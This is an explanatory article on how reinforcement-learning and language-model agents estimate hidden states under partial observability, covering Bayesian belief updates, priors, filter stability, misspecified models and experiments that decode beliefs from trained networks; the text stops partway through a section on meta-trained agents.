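# How reinforcement-learning agents infer hidden states, and what they do when observations contradict their priors

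## Background: hidden states, beliefs and priors

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called its policy. An episode is a single run from start to finish, such as one game or one household chore, and the next episode begins from a fresh starting state.

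In chess the agent can see the whole board, but in most problems part of the state is hidden. A robot in a maze sees only the corridor in front of it, and Murphy points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that one view of a door may fit many places in the maze, each of which calls for a different action. The agent therefore has to estimate the hidden state from its observations so far and its initial assumptions. Eventually it will observe something that does not fit those assumptions. To test whether a trained agent then changes its estimate, and whether it acts on the change, researchers must first settle what the estimate should be.

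### The tiger problem

The standard formal description of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, a reward function, a transition function T (how probable each next state is, given the current state and the action) and an observation function O (how probable each observation is, given the action and the state it led to). If every observation identifies the state, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

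Their toy example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The hidden state is the tiger's location, left or right. The agent can open either door or listen. Listening loses it 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the door with the prize earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. After the agent opens a door, the tiger returns to a random side.

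A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done. With two doors it comes down to one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Each new action and observation changes it in two steps. The agent first predicts, using the transition function to work out where the state has probably gone. Then it corrects the prediction, by weighting each state by how probable the actual observation would be there. In one line, for a belief b, an action a and an observation o:

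b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The formula is Bayes' rule, which the agent applies repeatedly. The sum is the prediction, the factor O in front of it is the correction, and the division only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before the agent listens, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.50. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves this belief unchanged. The agent then hears the tiger on the left. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425, and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the total of 0.50 gives a new belief of 0.85. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.97.

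The prediction step matters when the hidden state can change. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the others all look the same. The agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west (at a wall it stays put). Prediction alone gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four cells. The agent then fails to see the goal, which rules out the third cell, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The same formula applies whether or not the agent sees the goal.

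### Why the belief is enough

An agent that computes its belief correctly would gain nothing by keeping its whole history of actions and observations instead. In the tiger problem, the histories "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.97, and everything that can happen from then on has the same probabilities in both cases. The belief is therefore called a sufficient statistic of the history. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) makes the same point in terms of value: the best total reward obtainable after an action depends on the history only through the belief.

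The agent cannot choose well from the most probable state alone. "Left" is the best guess at a probability of 0.85 and also at 0.97, but opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 points on average at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. Listening again loses 1 point, so the agent should listen at 0.85 and open the door at 0.97. An agent that reacts only to its latest reading cannot distinguish these two cases.

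Kaelbling and colleagues computed that the best long-run policy for this game is to keep listening until one side is two readings ahead. When they lowered the sensor's accuracy from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five. In both cases, a program can play perfectly by counting readings, without storing any probabilities. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, because good play shows that the agent keeps the relevant information in some form but shows very little about the form.

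Agents rarely compute the exact belief outside toy problems. Doing so requires a correct model of the environment, which a learning agent usually lacks, and Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable" even with the model. Practical agents instead use the last few observations or a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers (its hidden state) from step to step and updates it with each new input. These networks aren't explicitly programmed to apply Bayes' rule, so whether they learn to do something similar is an empirical question. Lambrechts and colleagues found that the networks' hidden states grow more correlated with beliefs during training.

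### Four things called a prior

A prior is what an agent assumes before a given observation. Papers on this subject use the word for at least four different things.

In POMDP theory, the prior is usually the distribution over starting states. Baisero's lecture slides, *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, define it as the belief "prior to any observation". In the tiger problem, the prior assigns a probability of 0.50 to the tiger being behind each door.

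"Prior" can also mean the belief carried over from the previous step. In this sense, the prior is 0.85 when the second reading arrives, and most of that came from evidence. A strong prior of this kind may be entirely reasonable.

Training also fixes some assumptions in the agent's weights, the numbers that make up its neural network. Suppose the tiger was on the left in nine out of ten training episodes. An agent trained on those episodes would probably come to act as if the tiger is more likely to be on the left, even though nobody programmed in a prior of 0.9. Similarly, an agent trained with an 85% accurate sensor may rely just as heavily on a less accurate replacement.

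Agents built on language models also receive premises in a prompt, the written instructions given to the model. A premise such as "The tiger is behind the left-hand door" works like a prior but has no stated probability. The model might treat it as certain or as hearsay, and the person who wrote it usually hasn't said which they meant.

An agent's priors from training and from its prompt can disagree within a single episode. An agent whose training led it to expect the tiger on the left may read in its prompt that the tiger is on the right, and then hear it on the left. Saying that this agent "stuck to its prior" is not very informative without specifying which prior.

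### Contradiction and overweighting

An observation contradicts an agent's belief when it is much more probable under a state the agent considers unlikely than under the one it considers likely. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left, and the next reading comes from the right. That reading has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the right and 0.15 if it is on the left, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.7 in favour of the right.

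Overweighting the prior means moving less towards the evidence than a stated Bayesian reference would, given the same prior and observations. The reference is needed because whether an update is too small depends on the sensor's assumed accuracy. With the 85% sensor, the update formula takes the belief from 0.97 back down to 0.85. An agent that moved only to 0.95 would seem to overweight its prior, but 0.95 is also what the formula gives for a sensor that is right 65% of the time. The agent might be updating correctly but underestimating its sensor's accuracy, in which case its model of the sensor would need fixing rather than its updating.

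Many experiments supply no correct update against which to compare an agent's beliefs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) probes language-model agents for their beliefs and scores each answer by whether it agrees with the true state of the game. This score can show that a belief is wrong after an observation, but not how far it fell short of the correct update. That matters less when a game reports its own contents accurately, because an agent that has just read such a report and still believes the opposite is hard to justify by any sensible standard. It is a serious problem when evidence is noisy or planted, because the correct update may well be small.

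### Three failures that look alike

Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. This division helps to locate the fault when an agent keeps acting as before after an observation that contradicts its prior.

Suppose that the agent at 0.97 is about to open the right-hand door when it gets one extra reading for free, and the reading is "right". It should drop to 0.85 and listen again. Instead it opens the door. There are three ways to get there:

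| | Registers the reading | Belief in "left" afterwards | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | yes | 0.85 | listens again |
| Observation not registered | no | 0.97 | opens the right-hand door |
| Belief not revised | yes | 0.97 | opens the right-hand door |
| Action not changed | yes | 0.85 | opens the right-hand door |

The agent's action looks the same in the last three rows, so to tell them apart an experimenter also has to measure what the agent took in and what it now believes. The remedies differ too. Drawing more attention to the reading might help an agent that missed it, but would do nothing for an agent whose belief is already right and whose policy ignores it.

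An unchanged action can also be mistaken for a failure. After the first reading, the belief jumps from 0.50 to 0.85, but the action stays the same because listening is the right choice at both beliefs.

Wang and colleagues use two terms that fall within this scheme. Observational neglect is the symptom, in which an agent reasons or acts as if it had not received an observation. In their example, an agent looking for a knife receives a description of a table with a knife on it, reasons "I still need to find a knife", and searches elsewhere. Belief inertia is their proposed cause, in which the belief that their probe reads out persists after an observation contradicts it. The two need separate evidence, because the knife example is equally consistent with an agent that never took in the line about the table and one that took it in but failed to revise its belief.

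### Language-model agents and their training

A large language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by drawing one token at a time. A programmer can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a task and writes some reasoning followed by a command. A program executes the command and adds the result to the model's context, the text it receives as input, and the model writes again. This cycle of thought, action and observation is usually called ReAct, and the written reasoning is called chain of thought. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as a policy in a POMDP with two kinds of output: text, which does not change the environment, and actions, which query a tool or change the environment.

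An agent of this kind has access to every past observation, word for word, within the limits of its context. It has no separate place to store beliefs about the hidden state, so it has to work them out again from the transcript each time it writes.

A separate program can maintain an agent's beliefs, though most language-model agents have no such program. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) adds one for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which objects lie in unknown places. The program spreads the probability evenly over the containers where an object could be. When the agent finds one empty, the program sets that container's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so four drawers at 0.25 each become three at 0.33. The agent can query the result. This is the same update as in the tiger problem, but with a sensor that never errs.

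Training can shape how a model uses its transcript, and the two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model demonstrations of a task done well and adjust its weights to make those texts more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and developers adjust its weights to make the rewarded ones more probable. Developers often use both in sequence. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a common "cold start" that teaches the model the required format before reinforcement learning begins.

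Two reinforcement-learning algorithms recur in work on these agents. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from a given situation. The actual reward minus that prediction is the advantage, A. If r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

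where "clip" holds r within a small distance ε of 1. Actions that went better than expected become more probable, but there is no gain from pushing them past the limit in one update, and that keeps training stable.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic, which *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) calls GRPO's core innovation. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 point while the rest earn 0, the success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model has no difference in rewards to learn from.

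In their usual form, neither algorithm scores the agent's beliefs directly. The reward depends on whether the agent completes the task, sometimes with extra points for progress along the way, so a wrong belief lowers the reward only when it leads to a worse result. An agent that ignores a contradicting observation but still completes the task receives the full reward. Fine-tuning has a different weakness, because a model that imitates demonstrations in which nothing contradicts the plan gets no examples of revising a belief.

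## Theory: how far a contradicting observation should move a belief

When there are only two hidden states, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of "left" are its probability divided by the probability of "right", so a belief of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Each reading multiplies them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With the 85% tiger sensor, a "left" reading multiplies the odds of "left" by about 5.67, and a "right" reading divides them by the same amount.

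Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.99 that the tiger is on the left hears it on the right three times in a row. The odds of "left" fall from 99 to 17.5, 3.1 and then 0.54, so the belief falls to 0.95, 0.76 and then 0.35. The agent should therefore still favour "left" after two contradicting readings. The first such reading is not very surprising, because even at a belief of 0.99 the agent should expect to hear the tiger on the right about 16% of the time, and most of those readings would be sensor errors.

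With a 65% sensor, the same agent needs eight contradicting readings before "right" becomes the better guess. With a 99% sensor, one reading lowers its belief in "left" to exactly 0.50. An experimenter who asked the agent only where the tiger was would hear "left" after each of the first two readings from the 85% sensor, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored them. Asking for a probability would help, although the correct drop after the first reading is only about four percentage points.

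### Zero and nearly zero

An agent that gives a fixed state a prior of exactly zero can never raise that probability, because multiplying zero by 5.67 gives zero, however many readings come in. If the agent instead starts by giving "right" one chance in a million, eight "right" readings bring it to about even odds.

Zero probabilities can get into a model without anyone meaning to rule something out. A programmer may leave a possibility off the list of states, or may treat a sensor as infallible when it isn't. The belief-tracking program in ALFWorld can rule out containers it has found empty because nobody else moves the objects. In a real kitchen, someone might put the knife back in a drawer the program had found empty, and nothing in its model would lead it to search there again.

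The prediction step can raise a state's probability from zero. If the transition function allows the knife to return to the drawer, the drawer's probability becomes positive before the next observation, and the evidence can then raise it further.

### When the hidden state can change

Suppose the agent starts at 0.50 and hears "left" 20 times. If it assumes that the tiger can't move, its odds are now about 10¹⁵ to 1, and it will take 20 "right" readings to bring them back to even. If the tiger has moved, this will take about 29 readings on average, since some will wrongly point left.

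Now suppose the agent assumes a 1% chance at each step that the tiger switches sides. Before each reading, the prediction step turns a belief b into 0.98b + 0.01. During a long run of "left" readings, the belief before each reading levels off near 0.988 instead of approaching 1, because the prediction step eventually lowers the belief by as much as each reading raises it. Three contradicting readings then reduce it to 0.94, 0.69 and 0.28, so the agent's best guess changes after the third.

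The exact switching rate matters much less than whether it is zero. At 0.1% per step, the agent needs four contradicting readings instead of three. But if the tiger never moves, any three readings in a row still have about a 1 in 300 chance of all being wrong, and an agent that allows for switching will then wrongly change its belief.

An agent that is slow to notice a change may therefore be updating correctly on the assumption that nothing changes. An experimenter who moves the tiger halfway through needs to know whether the agent had reason to expect that the tiger could move. For a trained agent, that depends largely on what happened in training.

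Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, built similar protection into a method for agents whose model of the environment is slightly wrong. They point out that such an agent may give a possible state almost no probability, and may be unable to reverse this mistake. Their method performs the ordinary update, then mixes in a little of the uniform distribution, which gives every state the same probability. With two doors and 2% of the uniform distribution, the formula is again 0.98b + 0.01. This mixing has the same effect as assuming that the state occasionally jumps at random.

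### Forgetting a wrong starting belief

Two agents with different priors may receive the same observations. Whether they end up agreeing depends on filter stability. A filter is the rule for updating a belief after each action and observation. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) explains that a filter is stable if the influence of the initial belief fades, so that agents who start with different beliefs come to hold nearly the same one.

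Even-Dar and colleagues tied this forgetting to how informative the observations are. They defined a number γ, the value of observation, between 0 and 1. Take any two beliefs b and b′, and work out how probable each makes every possible observation. The two sets of predictions must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

‖O(b) − O(b′)‖ ≥ γ × ‖b − b′‖

Here O(b) is the distribution of observations that an agent with belief b should expect, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If γ is 1, each observation identifies the state. If γ is 0, at least two different beliefs lead to the same predictions, so a single observation can't help the agent choose between them. The 85% tiger sensor has a γ of 0.7, and the 65% sensor has a γ of 0.3.

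Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that forgetting is exponentially fast whenever γ is above zero at every step. They compared an agent that has the correct belief with one that starts from a uniform belief. In the informal version of their theorem, the expected distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most

(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S

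where S is the number of states. The theorem requires nothing of the transitions, so it covers a tiger that never moves as well as one that moves constantly. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) extends the result from a uniform start to a wide range of starting beliefs. A prior that gives zero probability to the true state remains out of reach, because the proofs require the mistaken belief to give some probability to every state that the correct belief considers possible.

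The bound describes how forgetting scales but does little to predict how many readings a particular agent needs. The lemma behind it includes a factor of γ⁴/2⁴⁰, which the informal version omits, and 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. In small problems like the tiger problem, beliefs converge far faster than the lemma guarantees.

The theorem also concerns averages, so two agents that both update correctly can disagree more immediately after a contradicting observation than they did before it. Golowich and colleagues give an example in which an unlikely observation drives two beliefs further apart, and the same thing happens with the tiger. Suppose one agent correctly believes "left" at 0.99 while another is at 0.50, a gap of 0.49. If the next reading is "left", they move to 0.998 and 0.85, and the gap shrinks to 0.15. If it is "right", they move to 0.95 and 0.15, and the gap grows to 0.80. The average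 gap falls to 0.25 because "left" is much more likely.

The guarantee disappears when observations are uninformative. If the sensor is right only 50% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no reading changes the odds. If the tiger also stays put, an agent that starts with a belief of 0.99 and updates correctly will still be at 0.99 after a thousand readings.

An agent's own choices can also keep a mistaken belief from being corrected. In the tiger problem, only listening provides information about where the tiger is now. An agent that starts with a mistaken belief of 0.99 may open a door without first collecting the readings that would have corrected that belief. The theorem covers any policy only because it assumes that every step brings an informative observation, whatever the agent does.

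Dobson and colleagues found that a seemingly small change in the condition can slow forgetting. They measured the differences between beliefs, and between predictions, by the square root of the sum of squares instead of the sum of absolute values, and replaced γ with the corresponding constant. They then constructed a POMDP in which some starting beliefs take a number of steps proportional to the number of states to converge, which could be a very long time in an environment with a million hidden states.

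Golowich and colleagues used fast forgetting to show that a policy can come close to the best possible reward using only a short window of recent actions and observations. But Dobson and colleagues showed that efficient planning doesn't always require fast forgetting. Their algorithm needs only a decoder that guesses the state from a single observation and, for every state, is right with at least some fixed probability. Under this condition, the correct belief may still depend on the entire history, so an agent that holds on to something it learned long ago isn't necessarily failing to adapt.

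All of this assumes that the agent's model is correct. Even-Dar and colleagues also worked out what happens when it is slightly wrong. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the average of log(P ÷ Q) over outcomes drawn from P. If Z is the expected divergence between the correct belief and the agent's, then at each step

new Z ≤ old Z + ε − α × (old Z)²

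The term ε is the error that the faulty model and the added uniform distribution introduce. The last term is the correction from the observations, with α proportional to γ². This correction grows with the square of the error, so it eventually balances ε, and the guaranteed upper limit on the error settles at √(ε ÷ α). More informative observations lower this limit, and if γ is zero, there is no guaranteed limit.

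### A model that leaves out the truth

A model can also be misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the true environment. This amounts to giving the truth a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence will fix it. The agent will still update, and it may become very confident in a false hypothesis.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no available hypothesis is true, the probability ends up confined, under certain conditions, to a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a more general result, in which belief concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how much each observation favours the truth over a hypothesis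 on average, so belief concentrates near the false hypotheses that the evidence counts against least.

For example, suppose the tiger sensor has broken and reports "left" 60% of the time, wherever the tiger is. The agent considers only two possibilities, that the tiger is on the left and 85% of readings will be "left", or that it is on the right and 15% will be. The divergence from the truth is 0.18 for the first and 0.53 for the second. After 100 readings, the agent has typically heard "left" 60 times and "right" 40 times. This lead of 20 puts its odds at about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of "left", even though the readings carry no information about where the tiger is.

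The agent had good evidence that something was wrong, because a working sensor with the tiger on the left should have produced about 15 "right" readings, and it produced 40. But the agent couldn't conclude that the sensor was broken, because none of its hypotheses described a broken sensor. If it had given 1% probability to a sensor that reports each side half the time, the same 100 readings would have put the odds at about 250,000 to 1 in favour of the broken sensor. That hypothesis isn't exactly true either, but it is close enough for the agent to detect the fault.

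Berk also showed that the asymptotic carrier can contain more than one hypothesis and that beliefs need not settle. The original agent's beliefs would behave this way if its sensor reported each side half the time. "Left" and "right" would then be equally far from the truth, and the difference between the two counts would wander at random. After 10,000 readings, a lead of 100 for one side is normal, and it corresponds to odds of about 10⁷⁵ to 1. Given long enough, the lead will reverse, and the agent will become just as certain of the other side.

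These results assume that the agent passively receives observations. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that update by Bayes' rule and act on their beliefs. The agent's actions affect what it observes, which changes its belief and then its next action. The paper notes that the actions of such an agent sometimes never converge.

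### When one reading is far from the prior

With two doors, an observation can only make an agent more or less sure of each. When the hidden state is a number, such as a distance or a temperature, the prior and the reading can disagree by any amount, and the correct response depends on details that are easy to overlook.

Suppose an agent's prior for a temperature is a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on 0 with variance 1, and a thermometer whose errors are also Gaussian with variance 1 reads 10. Bayes' rule gives a new belief centred on 5, with variance 0.5. Neither source supports that value, which is five standard deviations from both the prior's centre and the reading. Yet the agent is more confident than before, and as confident as it would have been if the thermometer had read 0. In this model, the weight of each source depends only on its variance, so the size of the disagreement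 affects neither the weights nor the agent's final confidence.

Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) worked out conditions under which an agent would instead reject one of the two sources. These conditions depend on the tails of the distributions, that is, on how quickly the probability falls away far from the centre. An error of 10 is practically impossible under a Gaussian, but merely unusual under a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, whose density falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviewed fifty years of work on such models and found that heavy tails typically let one source dominate, with the influence of the other partly or wholly disappearing as the conflict grows.

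Whether the prior or the observation dominates depends on which has the heavier tails. The table gives the most probable temperature after a single reading when the prior and the thermometer's errors are both Gaussian, and when one or the other instead follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1.

| Reading | Both Gaussian | Heavy-tailed prior | Heavy-tailed thermometer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
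| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.80 | 0.20 |

An agent with a heavy-tailed prior in effect assumes that its expectations are occasionally far off, so it accepts the reading of 10. If the thermometer errors are heavy-tailed instead, the agent assumes that thermometers occasionally go badly wrong. Its belief stays near 0, and the reading of 10 moves it less than a reading of 1 would. If both have heavy tails, the belief splits into two peaks, at about 0.1 and 9.9, and the agent needs another reading to decide between them.

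An agent that barely reacts to a wildly unexpected observation may therefore be updating correctly, given what it assumes about errors. We can say it overweights the prior only if we can show that this assumption is unreasonable, for instance because the sensor has never produced such an error. The theory also gives little guidance on what a large neural network should do. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs don't yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use, let alone the implicit assumptions of a trained agent.

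### The agent's own actions are not evidence

An agent needs to treat the actions in its history differently from the observations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from records of the expert's games.

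When the model watches the expert open box 1, it infers that the prize is there, which is correct because the expert knew where it was. When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it picks box 1, it treats its own choice as evidence, just as it treated the expert's, and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

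Their solution is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, an event that the agent brought about from outside the system that the model describes. If θ is the box with the prize, a is the action and o is the observation, the two calculations are

action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if the prize were in box θ. This factor is informative only if whoever chose the action knew θ.

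Suppose the agent opens box 1 and finds the frog. In the second calculation, box 1 gets zero probability and box 2 gets all of it, so the agent learns where the prize is. In the first calculation, box 1 gets zero because of the frog, and box 2 also gets zero because the expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize had been in box 2. The agent's own action has therefore ruled out the correct box, and the formula gives no answer.

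Milder versions of this error also distort beliefs. Suppose the expert picks the correct box only 90% of the time, and that after choosing box 1, but before opening it, the agent gets a hint that is right 85% of the time and points to box 2. The correct belief in box 1 is now 0.15. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence starts from odds of 9 to 1, divides by 5.67 for the hint and arrives at 0.61. It appears to be clinging to its prior, but it weighed the hint correctly and went wrong by treating a random choice as evidence.

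Agents may still learn from the effects of their actions, and sometimes an action determines the hidden state. If the agent puts the prize in box 1 itself, it should believe that the prize is there. The standard POMDP update handles this correctly. It uses the action to select the transition and observation probabilities, and it has no factor for how likely the agent was to choose that action. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally follows this convention, so the danger mainly concerns models that learn to predict whole sequences, including actions, and then generate the actions themselves.

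Language models learn in this way before any reinforcement learning begins. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined, illustrative conversation in which a fast-food assistant says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They also show that supervised training with suitable error signals can teach a model which items in the sequence to treat as observations and which as interventions.

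### What training for reward optimises

The usual objective of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward in a given POMDP (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*). This expectation averages over everything that can happen in that environment, weighted by probability. A policy that achieves the maximum must act as though it updates its beliefs correctly, at least wherever the update affects the reward. Those updates reflect the priors, sensor accuracy and switching rate that held in training.

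Because of the weighting, rare contradictions have very little effect on which policy training favours. Suppose the tiger switches sides unexpectedly in one training episode out of 10,000. Finding the prize instead of the tiger is worth 110 points, so handling these episodes perfectly gains at most 0.011 points per episode on average. If this requires the agent to listen one extra time in 2% of ordinary episodes, it loses 0.02 points per episode on average, and the policy that ignores the switch earns more. Favouring that policy is correct as long as switches remain equally rare after training.

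Developers often train a teacher that can see the hidden state in a simulator, then train a student that sees only the observations to copy it. Cai and colleagues show that this can fail to produce a nearly optimal student even when observations are informative. In the tiger problem, for example, a teacher that can see the tiger never listens, so a student that copies it never learns to listen. They also propose using the simulator's true states during training to teach the agent how to estimate its belief.

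Cai and colleagues point out that when an agent learns an explicit model of its environment, the model can be wrong about states the agent has rarely explored. The errors may even make observations in those states look uninformative, which would remove the condition that guarantees fast forgetting. An observation that contradicts everything an agent has learned is quite likely to come from one of these states.

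The training objective does not constrain how an agent responds to observations that never occur in training. Two policies that differ only in those responses earn the same training reward, even if one revises its belief sensibly and the other ignores the evidence. The network, the algorithm and chance determine which one training produces. So networks can come close to Bayesian behaviour on their training tasks and still ignore clear signals when the environment changes.

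## Decoding experiments: what trained agents hold in memory

To find out what a trained network has inferred, researchers run it on a problem whose correct belief they can compute, record the network's memory at each step, and test how much of the belief they can recover from the recording. These decoding experiments have found information about beliefs in many kinds of trained network, but they have also found some in untrained networks, which makes the results harder to interpret.

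### How agents build beliefs

The simplest design gives the agent a recurrent network and trains it on reward alone. As Lambrechts and colleagues point out, such a network updates its memory in the same form as Bayes' rule updates a belief. If b is the belief, h the network's hidden state, a the last action and o the new observation, then

exact belief: new b = f(b, a, o)

recurrent network: new h = u(h, a, o)

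Here f is the Bayesian update and u is the update learned in training. Only reward shapes u, so training does nothing to make the network store a fact that never affects its reward.

A transformer computes what it needs at each step from a fixed window of earlier inputs, rather than keeping a running summary of this kind. Frame stacking is a cruder version that gives the policy the last few observations together.

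Learned state-space models, the best known of which are in the Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also train the memory to predict. At each step, a Dreamer model estimates the hidden state before and after it receives the observation. These estimates correspond to the prediction and correction steps of the Bayesian update, though neither has to match the exact belief. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two estimates. Most of the penalty pulls the prediction towards the corrected estimate, but a smaller part pulls the corrected estimate towards the prediction, which mildly discourages large corrections.

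The Wasserstein Believer, by Raphaël Avalos and colleagues, presents a method that learns a compact model of the environment and trains a separate network to approximate the Bayesian update within that model. The method has guarantees on the quality of the approximation, but it uses the true state during training.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) separates learning beliefs from learning actions. A recurrent network learns only to predict the next observation and reward, and passes its estimate through a narrow layer called a bottleneck. The policy learns from reward and receives only the bottleneck's output.

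A student agent can be trained to imitate an expert that sees the true state in a simulator. Because the expert has already learned how to act, the student mostly has to learn to infer the state from its observations. Splitting the problem this way usually takes less training than learning both skills at once.

Engineers who already have a good model of the environment don't need to learn the belief. They can approximate it with a particle filter, which applies the prediction and correction steps to a large set of guesses about the state. In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) train policies on such sets of guesses. They note that an explicit belief helps after an accident, because investigators can check whether the belief was wrong or the policy made a bad decision.

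### Which designs work where

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, tested three agents with learned memory, two using recurrent networks and one using a transformer. Their benchmark, POBAX, includes mazes, the game Battleship and simulated robots that the agent sees only as images. All three agents did better than one that saw only the current observation, but worse than a reference with more information about the state. In Battleship, the reference was the average score of a policy that acts optimally on the exact belief, so the agents there scored lower than correct inference from the same observations would have allowed.

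Scores alone are still weak evidence about beliefs. Tao and colleagues also examined an older benchmark that hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints. Recurrent agents with partial observations often beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. Better inference of the hidden state can't explain that result. The width of the network and the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the results considerably. For POBAX, they therefore chose tasks in which giving an agent more of the state clearly raises its score.

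Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared imitation of an all-seeing expert with ordinary reinforcement learning from observations. The agents had to make a simulated walker, dog or humanoid walk or run, using images as input. The best imitation method was DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for situations that the student gets itself into. When the body responded to motor commands without randomness, DAgger beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks and trained faster. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning generally gained on imitation as the noise increased, and beat it at the higher noise levels. Reinforcement learning also sometimes improved when the agent could see more past frames, whereas the imitation student did not.

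Their explanation depends on how uncertain the correct belief is. Without motor noise, successive observations narrow the belief, so the student soon knows nearly as much as the expert. Motor noise keeps adding uncertainty that the expert never faces, so the student can only copy a blend of what the expert would do in the states the student can't tell apart. Training the expert with more motor noise than the student would face improved the student, probably because such an expert acts more similarly in similar states. None of these tasks required agents to gather information deliberately, and such imitation is known to fail in tasks that do.

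### Comparing a network with the ideal agent

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made one of the first systematic comparisons between meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents. In meta-training, each episode gives the agent a new task from a fixed family, such as choosing between two slot machines whose win rates change from one episode to the next. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode, so the agent can learn about the current machines only through its memory.

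They chose ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks for which the best possible behaviour is computable. In one of them, each machine's win rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The ideal agent then needs only to count wins and losses, and after w wins and l losses it should expect the next play to win with probability

(w + 1) ÷ (w + l + 2)

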